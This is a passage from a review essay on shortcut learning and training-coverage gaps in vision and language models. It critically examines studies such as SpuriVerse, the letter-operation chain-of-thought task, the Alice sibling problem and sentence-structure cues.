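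The next table gives accuracy, followed in brackets by the share of errors that were background-driven. The DFN model had the highest average accuracy of the 18 models tested.

| Model | New background | Also a smaller object | Also a new viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 (OpenAI) | 52.2% (15.6%) | 25.0% (33.9%) | 26.1% (16.8%) |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16, high resolution | 64.9% (20.3%) | 36.4% (39.3%) | 30.5% (24.8%) |
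| CLIP ViT-H/14 (DFN, filtered data) | 65.2% (15.9%) | 39.3% (30.4%) | 36.7% (16.8%) |

Shrinking the object and changing the viewpoint lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's model by about the same amount, but apparently for different reasons. With smaller objects, the share of background-driven errors doubled. Fatima and colleagues had found that ImageNet classifiers also relied more on the background when the object was small. The pictures with shrunken objects are both unusual and misleading. With new viewpoints, the share of background-driven errors hardly changed, so most of the added errors seem to come from unfamiliar or uninformative views rather than a stronger background shortcut. The editing model may also have distorted some objects, which would lower accuracy without any shortcut.

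Agarwal and colleagues suggest that filtered training data reduces reliance on backgrounds, but their results are mixed. When objects were small, 50.7 per cent of errors by a ViT-B/32 trained on DataComp were background-driven, compared with 38.2 per cent for OpenAI's version.

### Filtering errors for misleading cues

Backgrounds are only one kind of context. A chat model shown a sunny scene might answer that it is raining because somebody is holding an umbrella. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, collected such cases from ordinary multiple-choice questions about pictures, without choosing the cues beforehand.

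GPT-4o answered 55,911 questions from four existing benchmarks and got 11,225 wrong. It then examined its errors and attributed 1,717 to a misleading cue. Its instructions for this step described such a cue as the most likely cause, so the later checks matter more. People reviewed the 1,717 cases and accepted 194.

For each of these, an image generator made ten new pictures with the cue and ten without it, all with the same right answer. In the umbrella example, both sets would show sunshine, but only one would include an umbrella. If $A_f$ is the accuracy of model $f$, the researchers kept a case when

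$$\max_f \left[A_f(\text{without cue}) - A_f(\text{with cue})\right] \ge 0.30$$

where $f$ could be GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max. This left 124 kinds of cue. Each comes with the original picture and the ten generated ones that include the cue, which makes 1,364 questions in all.

The paired pictures are good evidence that the cue matters, since both sets are artificial and differ mainly in the cue. But ten pictures per set is a small sample. A model whose true accuracy was 50 per cent on both sets would show a difference of at least 30 points in the required direction about 13 per cent of the time by chance, and any of three models could qualify a case. Some of the 124 cues may therefore have qualified by chance.

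The cues also vary in kind. The largest category, 37 per cent of the cases, is questions about an inconspicuous part of a picture dominated by something else. Another third involve things that usually appear together, such as ski poles and skiing. A few involve lookalikes, such as a mannequin mistaken for a person, and it is debatable whether those are shortcuts.

### Why the scores are so low

The best of 15 models scored 37.9 per cent on the 124 original pictures, below the 40.7 per cent that random guessing would have scored. The best closed model, Qwen-VL-Max, scored 37.1 per cent. GPT-4o scored 15.3 per cent, although it had answered 80 per cent of the source questions correctly.

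The questions were chosen from those GPT-4o had got wrong the first time, so it could score above zero only where its answers varied between attempts. This selection also lowers the other models' scores to the extent that they make the same mistakes. Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. The second will correctly answer about 80 per cent of the questions the first got wrong if their errors are unrelated, and none if their errors are identical. A score of 37 per cent therefore shows that the models share many of GPT-4o's errors, but not how often a misleading cue causes an error in ordinary use. The 124 cases are about 1 per cent of GPT-4o's errors, though the strict filtering probably excluded other such cases.

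This affects the generated pictures less, because nobody selected them one by one for errors. On these pictures, OpenAI's reasoning models o4-mini and o3, neither of which was used in the filtering, scored 51.5 and 50.0 per cent, compared with 82.0 and 85.5 per cent on a random sample of ordinary questions. But the ordinary sample contains different questions. The generated pictures without the cue would have been a better control, because they share the question and the answer.

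Yang and colleagues also raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the originals from 16.1 to 41.9 per cent by warning it that the picture might contain misleading features and asking it to describe them before answering. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell by only two points. GPT-4o could evidently detect much of the information it needed in these pictures but had given it too little weight, which fits a shortcut better than a coverage gap.

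All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores may not apply to current ones.

### What fine-tuning taught the models

Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned two small open models, Llama 3.2 11B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B. They split the 124 cues so that the test contained only kinds of cue absent from training, and averaged the results over five such splits. The table gives accuracy on original pictures with the unseen cues and on ordinary questions.

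| Fine-tuning data | Unseen cues: Llama | Unseen cues: Qwen | Ordinary questions: Llama | Ordinary questions: Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 35.2% | 73.4% | 81.2% |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8% | 34.4% | 71.2% | 79.8% |
| Original pictures with cues | 59.2% | 45.6% | 66.5% | 81.4% |
| Generated pictures with cues | 80.0% | 78.4% | 56.8% | 67.2% |
| Generated pictures and ordinary questions | 71.2% | 64.8% | 64.7% | 74.5% |

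Training on ordinary questions controlled for familiarity with the multiple-choice format. It helped Llama a little and Qwen not at all, so familiarity with the format cannot explain the rise to 78.4 per cent. Familiarity with generated pictures cannot explain it either, because the models were tested on the original pictures.

Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned a general skill of avoiding shortcuts and attending to the whole scene. However, in every training example with a cue, the answer the cue suggested was wrong. A model could do well by learning to reject the most obvious answer, and this rule would work just as well on unseen cues. It would also lower accuracy where the obvious answer is right, and accuracy on ordinary questions did fall, by 14 points for Qwen and 17 for Llama. Yang and colleagues interpret this loss as a sign that models need shortcuts to perform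 well, but overcorrection would explain it equally well.

The models may also have learned which answers tend to be correct. Random guessing would score 40.7 per cent, which implies that many questions had only two options. If these often asked whether something was present when the cue wrongly suggested it was, a model could score higher by answering "no" more often. Language models given sentence diagrams improved on HANS in much the same way.

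The controls therefore rule out familiarity with the format, but they do not show that the model has learned to weigh context properly in general. A better test would also include pictures in which the cue is right, such as umbrellas in the rain. A model that had learned to use the whole scene would answer correctly on both kinds of picture, but one that had only learned to discount umbrellas would get the rainy pictures wrong. Another useful control would be to train on the generated pictures without the cue.

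Pictures of altered objects, such as a dog with five legs, need similar controls. Few training pictures show five-legged dogs, and nearly everything else about the dog misleadingly suggests four legs. If a model answers "four", it may be relying on a learned association between dogs and four legs, or it may be bad at counting legs. Asking it to count the legs of an invented creature would help separate these explanations. If it correctly counted five legs on the creature but still answered "four" for the dog, the learned association would be the likelier cause.

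## Language models on new combinations and altered questions

A language model's wrong answers to a familiar question with one detail changed are as hard to interpret as wrong answers about a picture of a five-legged dog. Outsiders rarely know what a large model's training data contained, so they cannot check whether the relevant examples were missing. Researchers can avoid this problem by training models on data they have made themselves.

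### Two operations on strings of letters

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, studied chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a language model writes intermediate steps before its answer. They invented a task with two operations on a string of letters. Substitution replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. Shifting moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. The model receives a string and two operations to apply in order, and must write the result of each.

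The table shows how often the whole response was right, including the intermediate step.

| What was new in the test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No new operations or pairs | 100% |
| A new pair of familiar operations | 0.01% |
| A pair with one unfamiliar operation | 0% |
| A pair with only unfamiliar operations | 0% |
| Familiar letters in new arrangements | 0% |
| Unfamiliar letters | 0% |
| Strings of 2, 3, 5 or 6 letters, after training on 4 | 0% |

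The two operations make four possible pairs. Models trained on three of them and tested on the fourth, substitution twice, got the first step right every time but almost never got the final answer right. According to Zhao and colleagues, the models were copying the most similar pair from training, substitution followed by a shift. For the string ABCD, the correct steps are NOPQ and then ABCD again, but a model that follows the familiar pair writes NOPQ and then OPQN.

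Even the rare right answers came from the wrong rule. For a string such as ANAN, substitution and shifting both give NANA, so a model can apply the wrong operation and still be right. Only 26 of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings (0.006 per cent) give the same result under both operations, which is enough to explain an accuracy that rounds to 0.01 per cent.

A related test produced the opposite pattern. Models trained only on substitution followed by a shift got every final answer right when the order was reversed, but got every intermediate step wrong. The two operations give the same result in either order, so the models could keep using the familiar order and still reach the right answer. Checking only the answers would have suggested that the models generalised perfectly. When the researchers used a third operation for which the order does matter, the models got every answer wrong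 too.

These errors suggest a shortcut, because they are what a model would produce by following the familiar pattern. The errors on length also suggest one, because models trained on four-letter strings added or removed letters to make other strings fit that length. But the shortcut could persist only because the training data contained nothing to contradict it, as in CoinRun.

Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on data that included a small share of the missing examples. For a new pair of operations, about 0.015 per cent was generally enough for accuracy to rise quickly. By the reasoning of Liu and colleagues' dose test, the models had already learned most of what the new pair required. New strings of letters were harder, and the effect of fine-tuning depended on how similar the added strings were to the test strings. Accuracy rose quickly when they were close, but stayed at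 its lowest level when they were three edits apart. The models had apparently learned how to apply the operations to particular strings, but not that the operations work the same way on any string.

### What the letter task can show about larger models

Zhao and colleagues present their results as support for a general view that step-by-step reasoning works only near the training data. They prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the average loss on the test satisfies

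$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat R_{\text{train}} + 2B\,\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $\hat R_{\text{train}}$ is the average training loss, $B$ is the largest possible loss on one example and $n$ is the number of training examples. The distance $\Delta$ between the training and test distributions runs from 0, when they are identical, to 1, when they have nothing in common.

This bound does not explain the failures. If the test uses a pair of operations that never occurs in training, then $\Delta = 1$, and the bound allows an average loss of $2B$ or more. The loss can never exceed $B$, so the bound rules nothing out. It also gives the same result for a new pair of familiar operations as for two entirely new operations, although the first case ought to be much easier to learn.

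Zhao and colleagues trained models with between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and found similar failures at every size. They also fine-tuned two existing models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B, on the letter task, with similar results. Size alone is therefore unlikely to solve the problem when the training examples are this narrow.

However, the larger models apparently answered these questions at random before fine-tuning, so the notation was probably unfamiliar to them. They had to learn it from the same narrow set of examples and could not easily draw on anything they had already learned about codes or alphabets. The results show what large models learn from a narrow set of examples, but are weaker evidence of how such a model would respond to a new combination of operations it had already learned from varied text.

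The other limitation is the number of operations, because three pairs give a model very little evidence that any operation can follow any other.

### More functions and more positions

Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, used six operations instead of two. In one experiment, each operation replaced symbols according to its own random table. The researchers trained small transformers on about 29 of the 36 ordered pairs of operations and tested them on the rest. Models that learned to write the intermediate results were almost always right on the new pairs. The larger number of training pairs is a plausible reason the result differs so much from Zhao and colleagues', though the studies also differ in other ways.

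Models that had learned to give only the final answer scored zero on the same test. They did much better in some tests with ordinary text operations, such as sorting letters or finding the most frequent one, because different sequences of these operations can have the same effect. For example, sorting a string and then taking its most frequent letter gives the same answer as taking the most frequent letter and then sorting. A model that learned one of these sequences in training can answer the other correctly without combining the operations.

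Pruthi and colleagues measured the share of test sequences with an equivalent in the training data. Accuracy was 4 per cent when no test sequence had an equivalent and 70 per cent when all of them did. A model can therefore score well on new combinations by using a shortcut that happens to work, but the high score disappears when the test requires a function the model has never learned.

Writing out the steps did not protect models from every gap. Pruthi and colleagues also varied where each operation appeared in the sequence. If $p_j(f)$ is the share of training sequences with operation $f$ in position $j$, and $q_j(f)$ is the corresponding share in the test, then the difference between training and test sequences of length $k$ is

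$$D_{\text{pos}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sum_{f} q_j(f)\,\ln\frac{q_j(f)}{p_j(f)}$$

If sorting comes first in 90 per cent of training sequences and 10 per cent of test sequences, and a second operation comes first in the rest, the first position contributes 0.8 × ln 9 = 1.76 to the sum. If an operation appears in a position in the test sequences but never in that position in training, the measure is infinite, as was the ideal weight for a missing group.

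Accuracy fell steadily as this difference grew, whether or not the models wrote out the steps. It fell faster when the data contained equivalent sequences, which Pruthi and colleagues attribute to shortcut learning. Models that wrote out the steps also did well only on sequences about as long as those in training, as in the letter task.

### More kinds of noun phrase

A model can also learn to handle a missing combination from examples of other combinations. In *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) trained small transformers to translate English sentences into logical formulas. Noun phrases such as "the cake on the plate" appeared only as objects in the training data, while the test used such phrases as subjects, as in "The pizza in the oven burned."

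The researchers then added other kinds of noun phrase, but never the tested kind as a subject. Each row of the table includes the additions in the rows above it.

| Training sentences | Accuracy on the new subjects |
|---|---|
| Original kinds of noun phrase | 1.7% |
| Phrases like "a dog eating a bone", as subjects | 6.2% |
| The same phrases as objects | 16.8% |
| Adjectives | 26.0% |
| Relative clauses, as in "a mouse that walked" | 55.4% |
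| Plurals | 69.3% |
| More verb tenses | 73.3% |
| Two invented kinds of noun phrase | 92.4% |

The additions also made the training set larger. To test whether size alone helped, Moisio and colleagues gave the first model in the table 60 per cent more sentences, made by swapping words in the original ones, and it did no better. Adding verb tenses, which increased variety only in verbs, produced a small gain well within the differences between training runs. Performance depended on how many ways of building the kind of phrase in the test appeared in the training set.

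Their explanation is that a model has to discover that all noun phrases are interchangeable. If several kinds of noun phrase occur both as subjects and as objects, it can infer that another kind will too. In an earlier experiment that supports this, accuracy on the withheld structure was 32.0 per cent when phrases like "a dog eating a bone" appeared as both subjects and objects, but 0.2 per cent when they appeared only as subjects.

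Previous studies had concluded that new sentence structures are harder for transformers than new words. Moisio and colleagues point out that the training data in those studies contained hundreds of nouns but only a few kinds of noun phrase. They made 120 versions of a simpler dataset of movement commands, separately varying the number of verbs and the number of each of two kinds of larger structure. In all three cases, accuracy on a withheld item rose from 0–3 per cent to 60–90 per cent as the number of similar items grew.

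More variety could also lower accuracy when the amount of data was fixed. With 90 extra verbs in the training set, models were right about the withheld verb 93 per cent of the time. Accuracy fell to 76 per cent when the researchers also added 90 kinds of verb phrase, which left fewer examples of each item. Developers therefore need to know which kind of variety a new task will require.

These results suggest that the complete failures in the letter task came more from narrow training data than from a fixed limit of transformers. They also mean that a coverage gap is harder to recognise in a large model, because the model may handle a combination that never appeared in its training data if it has trained on enough related ones.

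### Alice's brother

Large models have trained on far more varied text, but Song, Han and Goodman (2026) conclude in their survey, *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, that significant failures persist even in seemingly simple scenarios.

In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) tested one such scenario, which they call the "Alice in Wonderland" problem. Alice has $N$ brothers and $M$ sisters, and the model has to say how many sisters her brother has. The answer is $M + 1$, because Alice is his sister too. The researchers used four pairs of numbers, none above 7, and asked each version at least 30 times.

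GPT-4 was almost always right with one pair of numbers and almost always wrong with another. Across the four pairs, GPT-4o was right on average 59 per cent of the time, Claude 3 Opus 51 per cent and GPT-4 48 per cent. Most of the other models scored below 40 per cent, and several never gave a right answer.

To check that the models had the necessary skills, the researchers kept the description of the family but asked how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, and how many girls there are in total. Models that had failed on the original problem did well on these questions, and the large swings mostly disappeared. The last question has the same answer as the original, $M + 1$. The models could therefore do the arithmetic and identify Alice as a girl, so a lack of these basic skills does not explain their errors.

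A simple shortcut does not fully explain the swings in accuracy either. A model that always left Alice out of the count would answer $M$, which is wrong for every pair of numbers, so its accuracy would stay at zero. Some wrong rules do give the right answer for certain numbers. For example, if Alice has four brothers and three sisters, a model that repeats the number of brothers will be right. But Nezhurina and colleagues checked for this and found that when the better models gave a right answer, their reasoning was also right.

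The numbers must therefore have influenced which method the models used. The models may have matched each version to different problems from their training data. They tended to repeat particular wrong answers, which fits a wrong rule better than random guessing. To identify the rule, researchers would need to test many more pairs of numbers, chosen so that different wrong rules predict different answers. Nezhurina and colleagues acknowledge that the small number of variations is a key limitation of their test.

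### When a model has trained on the test

Nezhurina and colleagues published the problem in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released a month later, solved it almost every time, whichever pair of numbers it contained. But the model did much worse on a similar problem about Alice and Bob that was still unpublished. The researchers suspect that the original problem was in the model's training data.

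The researchers could not check this, so they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, which had scored close to zero, on examples of the original problem to see whether such training would have the same effect. The model then solved most versions of that problem almost perfectly but still did badly on the one about Alice and Bob. It had learned to answer one form of the question. A high score on a published problem is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned the underlying method.

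### Models trained to reason

Newer models receive extra training in working through problems at length before they answer. Nezhurina and colleagues tested these models on less well-known versions of the problem to reduce the chance that the models had already seen them. One version replaces brothers and sisters with male and female friends. The table compares scores on this version with those on MATH-500, a set of much harder mathematics problems. "Distilled" models learned from reasoning that a larger model had written.

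| Model | MATH-500 | Friends problem |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 89.0% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 58.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, Llama 70B | 94.5% | 53.7% |
| o1-mini | 90.0% | 52.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, Llama 8B | 89.1% | 15.0% |
| OpenThoughts3-7B | 90.0% | 7.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, Qwen 32B | 94.3% | 0.3% |

On average across this version and two harder ones, the largest models without reasoning training scored well below 20 per cent. Most reasoning models with about 32 billion parameters scored between 30 and 60 per cent, and their accuracy still varied widely with the numbers in the question. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini scored above 70 per cent and varied much less, but the researchers could not rule out that these models had been trained on similar problems.

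Reasoning training therefore helped a great deal on average, but not in every case. A model could score 94.3 per cent on difficult mathematics and still score close to zero on a question about friends. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may score differently.

### Changed numbers, irrelevant clauses and altered premises

GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark by Mirzadeh and colleagues, also uses templates to generate variations, in this case of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. Nezhurina and colleagues say that it gives no conclusive evidence of a breakdown in strong models, because models such as GPT-4o handled the variations well. Zhao and colleagues, however, cite it as evidence that distracting phrases and other irrelevant changes can greatly lower accuracy. Both can be right, because changing the numbers and adding a distracting phrase test different things.

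Changing the numbers in a problem does not change the method needed to solve it. If a model's accuracy falls after such a change, the model may have memorised the original answer, or the method it uses may depend partly on the numbers. Larger numbers can also make the arithmetic harder, so a fair test has to keep the new numbers in a similar range to the originals, as the Alice problem does.

Adding an irrelevant clause to a problem changes neither the method nor the answer. Suppose the Alice problem also mentions that two of her brothers play football. If most problems in the training data give only the numbers needed for the answer, a model can learn to use every number it finds, so it might add or subtract the two footballers. That error would be good evidence of a shortcut. The counterexamples missing from the training data would be problems with unneeded numbers. A fall in accuracy without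 this pattern of errors is weaker evidence of a shortcut.

An altered premise changes the right answer. If the problem is about a boy called Tom instead of Alice, his brother has $M$ sisters, not $M + 1$. A model that still answers $M + 1$ is answering the familiar problem. Of the three kinds of change, this one gives the clearest evidence of a shortcut, since a model using the shortcut would give a specific wrong answer. But the evidence is weaker if the alteration doesn't look deliberate. If the problem kept the name Alice and only changed "she" to "he", a model might reasonably treat the change as a typing error and answer the original question.

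A coverage gap could cause errors in all three tests, so each needs a control. The questions about Alice's siblings are a good example of a control because they use the same family and similar arithmetic without the difficult step.

### Sentence structure as a cue

Altered questions can also reveal cues that have nothing to do with numbers. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) found that language models can learn to associate a sentence's grammatical structure with its subject area. In their main example, a model correctly answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" and gives the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a meaningless question with the same sequence of parts of speech.

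To study this under controlled conditions, the researchers fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of open language models, on 21,606 statements that link two names, such as a place and its country. Each kind of fact had its own sentence structure. They worded every statement as a mere association between the two names, so that the vocabulary would not reveal the kind of fact. They then asked for the second name, using either the usual structure for that kind of fact or the structure for another kind. The table gives the accuracy of the largest model, which has 13 billion parameters.

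| Wording | Usual structure | Structure of another kind of fact |
|---|---|---|
| Same words as in training | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase with a new structure | 84% | 50% |

Accuracy fell by more than half when the wording stayed the same as in training and only the sentence structure no longer suited the fact. The drop was no smaller for the larger model, at 51 percentage points with 1 billion parameters and 54 points with 13 billion.

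The high score with antonyms suggests that the model paid little attention to some of the words. But people often answer a garbled question by guessing what the speaker meant, and a model that names France when asked where Paris is "undefined" may be doing something similar. The low score with random words shows that structure alone was usually not enough to produce the expected answer, so the nonsense question about Paris is not a typical example.

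The drop could also reflect a coverage gap, because the training data never paired a fact with the structure used for another kind of fact. The accuracy scores do not show whether the wrong answers matched the structure, for example by naming a musical genre when a question about a country used the structure for genres.

Shaib and colleagues then looked for the same effect in models they had not fine-tuned themselves. They took questions from FlanV2, a collection of tasks for training models to follow instructions, and tried each one with several templates. On a sentiment classification task, they replaced words in the templates with synonyms. OLMo-2 7B was right 85 per cent of the time with templates they counted as belonging to the question's subject area and 48 per cent with the others. GPT-4o scored 69 and 36 per cent, and Llama 4 Maverick scored 33 per cent with both kinds.

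The way the researchers sorted the templates weakens this evidence. They could not see how often each template had appeared with each question in training, so they counted a template as familiar for a question if the model answered correctly with it, and as unfamiliar otherwise. Changing a few words usually does not change whether a template works, so a large difference between the two groups would appear even if some templates were simply clearer than others.

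Shaib and colleagues call the results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because they could not confirm that either model was trained on FlanV2. They also did not test reasoning models. Their controlled experiment is good evidence that language models can learn to rely on sentence structure, but we do not know how often this causes errors in ordinary use.

A similar cue could mislead a language model that chooses between tools, such as a calculator and a search engine. If nearly all the calculation requests in its training data had the same grammatical form, it might learn to use the calculator whenever a request had that form. Researchers could test for this by swapping the grammatical forms of calculation and search requests without changing their meaning.

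### Counting examples in open and closed data

Researchers cannot count the relevant training examples for a closed model. If the model answers an unusual question correctly, it may have used a general method, or its training data may have included the same question. A wrong answer may result from missing examples or from many misleading ones.

Researchers can run better tests on models with open training data. They can confirm that a test question is absent from the data, count how often a cue agrees with the right answer, and count the counterexamples, as Tu and colleagues did for word overlap. They could also choose questions with different numbers of related training examples and see whether accuracy rises with that number, as it does for objects in captioned pictures. Shaib and colleagues used this advantage only in part, because they knew that OLMo-2 had trained on the tasks in their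 test but used the model's answers to estimate which templates were familiar.

A text search also finds only examples that look relevant. In experiments by Pruthi and colleagues, two sequences of operations could look completely different and still do the same thing. A model's apparent ability to handle new problems can therefore depend almost entirely on how researchers define "new". When two sequences counted as equivalent if their outputs matched on at least 1 per cent of inputs, models scored 4 per cent on test sequences with no equivalent in training. When the threshold was 95 per cent, many partly equivalent sequences remained in the training data, and models scored 84 per cent.

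The same difficulty affects tests of larger models on real tasks. Pruthi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to predict the output of short computer programs from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. With the amount of training data held constant, accuracy rose substantially when the data included other programs that did the same job as the test programs, and only slightly when it did not. Replacing the programs' names with random text made no difference, so the model was not simply linking names to outputs.

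This suggests that much of the improvement came from better coverage of particular functions. The evidence is not conclusive, because programs that do the same job may also be similar in other ways, and Pruthi and colleagues do not claim that equivalence is the only explanation.

### Which cause dominates

The evidence that coverage gaps cause failure is strongest for small models, where researchers control the training data. Moisio and colleagues raised accuracy from almost zero to over 90 per cent by adding related kinds of phrase to that data, without changing the architecture. In the letter task, the wrong answers followed a shortcut, but the shortcut depended on a gap that a few examples of a new pair could fill. For such models, poor coverage seems to be a more basic problem than shortcut learning.

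Large models are a different case because their training data contain many more combinations. Their answers to the control questions about Alice's family suggest that they had the necessary knowledge and skills but did not combine them reliably. This is some evidence against a simple gap in content and fits a shortcut better, though the cause could also be that the training data had too few problems requiring that combination of skills.

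Results from reasoning training help to choose between these explanations. The s1.1-32B model, which learned to reason from a small number of worked examples unrelated to the Alice problems, scored 69.8 per cent on the friends version. The examples probably taught the model to use knowledge it already had, since so few unrelated examples are unlikely to have filled a gap in its knowledge of families or friends. Last-layer retraining similarly teaches image classifiers to use what they have already learned.

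Reasoning can also help with coverage gaps, because it divides an unfamiliar problem into familiar steps. The best evidence comes from Pruthi and colleagues' random tables. Among models trained on the same pairs of operations, those that gave only the final answer scored zero on new pairs, while those that wrote out the steps were almost always right. But the models in the letter task also wrote out their steps, and still continued with a familiar second step when the question required a different one. Writing out steps helps only if the model can carry out each step in a new context, which again depends on the variety of its training data.

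Reasoning training has therefore plausibly reduced both causes of failure in large models, but the evidence does not show by how much. Developers often train reasoning models on many additional problems, so some of the improvement may come from better coverage. Reasoning training also does not reliably carry over from hard mathematics to simple questions, as the distilled Qwen model's score of 0.3 per cent on the friends problem shows.

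On current evidence, neither shortcut learning nor coverage gaps are clearly the main cause of failure in large language models. When a model can answer all the control questions but fails on an altered version, a shortcut is the better first guess. When it fails on a new combination of operations or functions and nothing in the question is misleading, a coverage gap is more likely. To test these guesses properly, researchers would need two versions of an open model, one with reasoning training and one without, and questions for which they had counted both the related training examples and the counterexamples.
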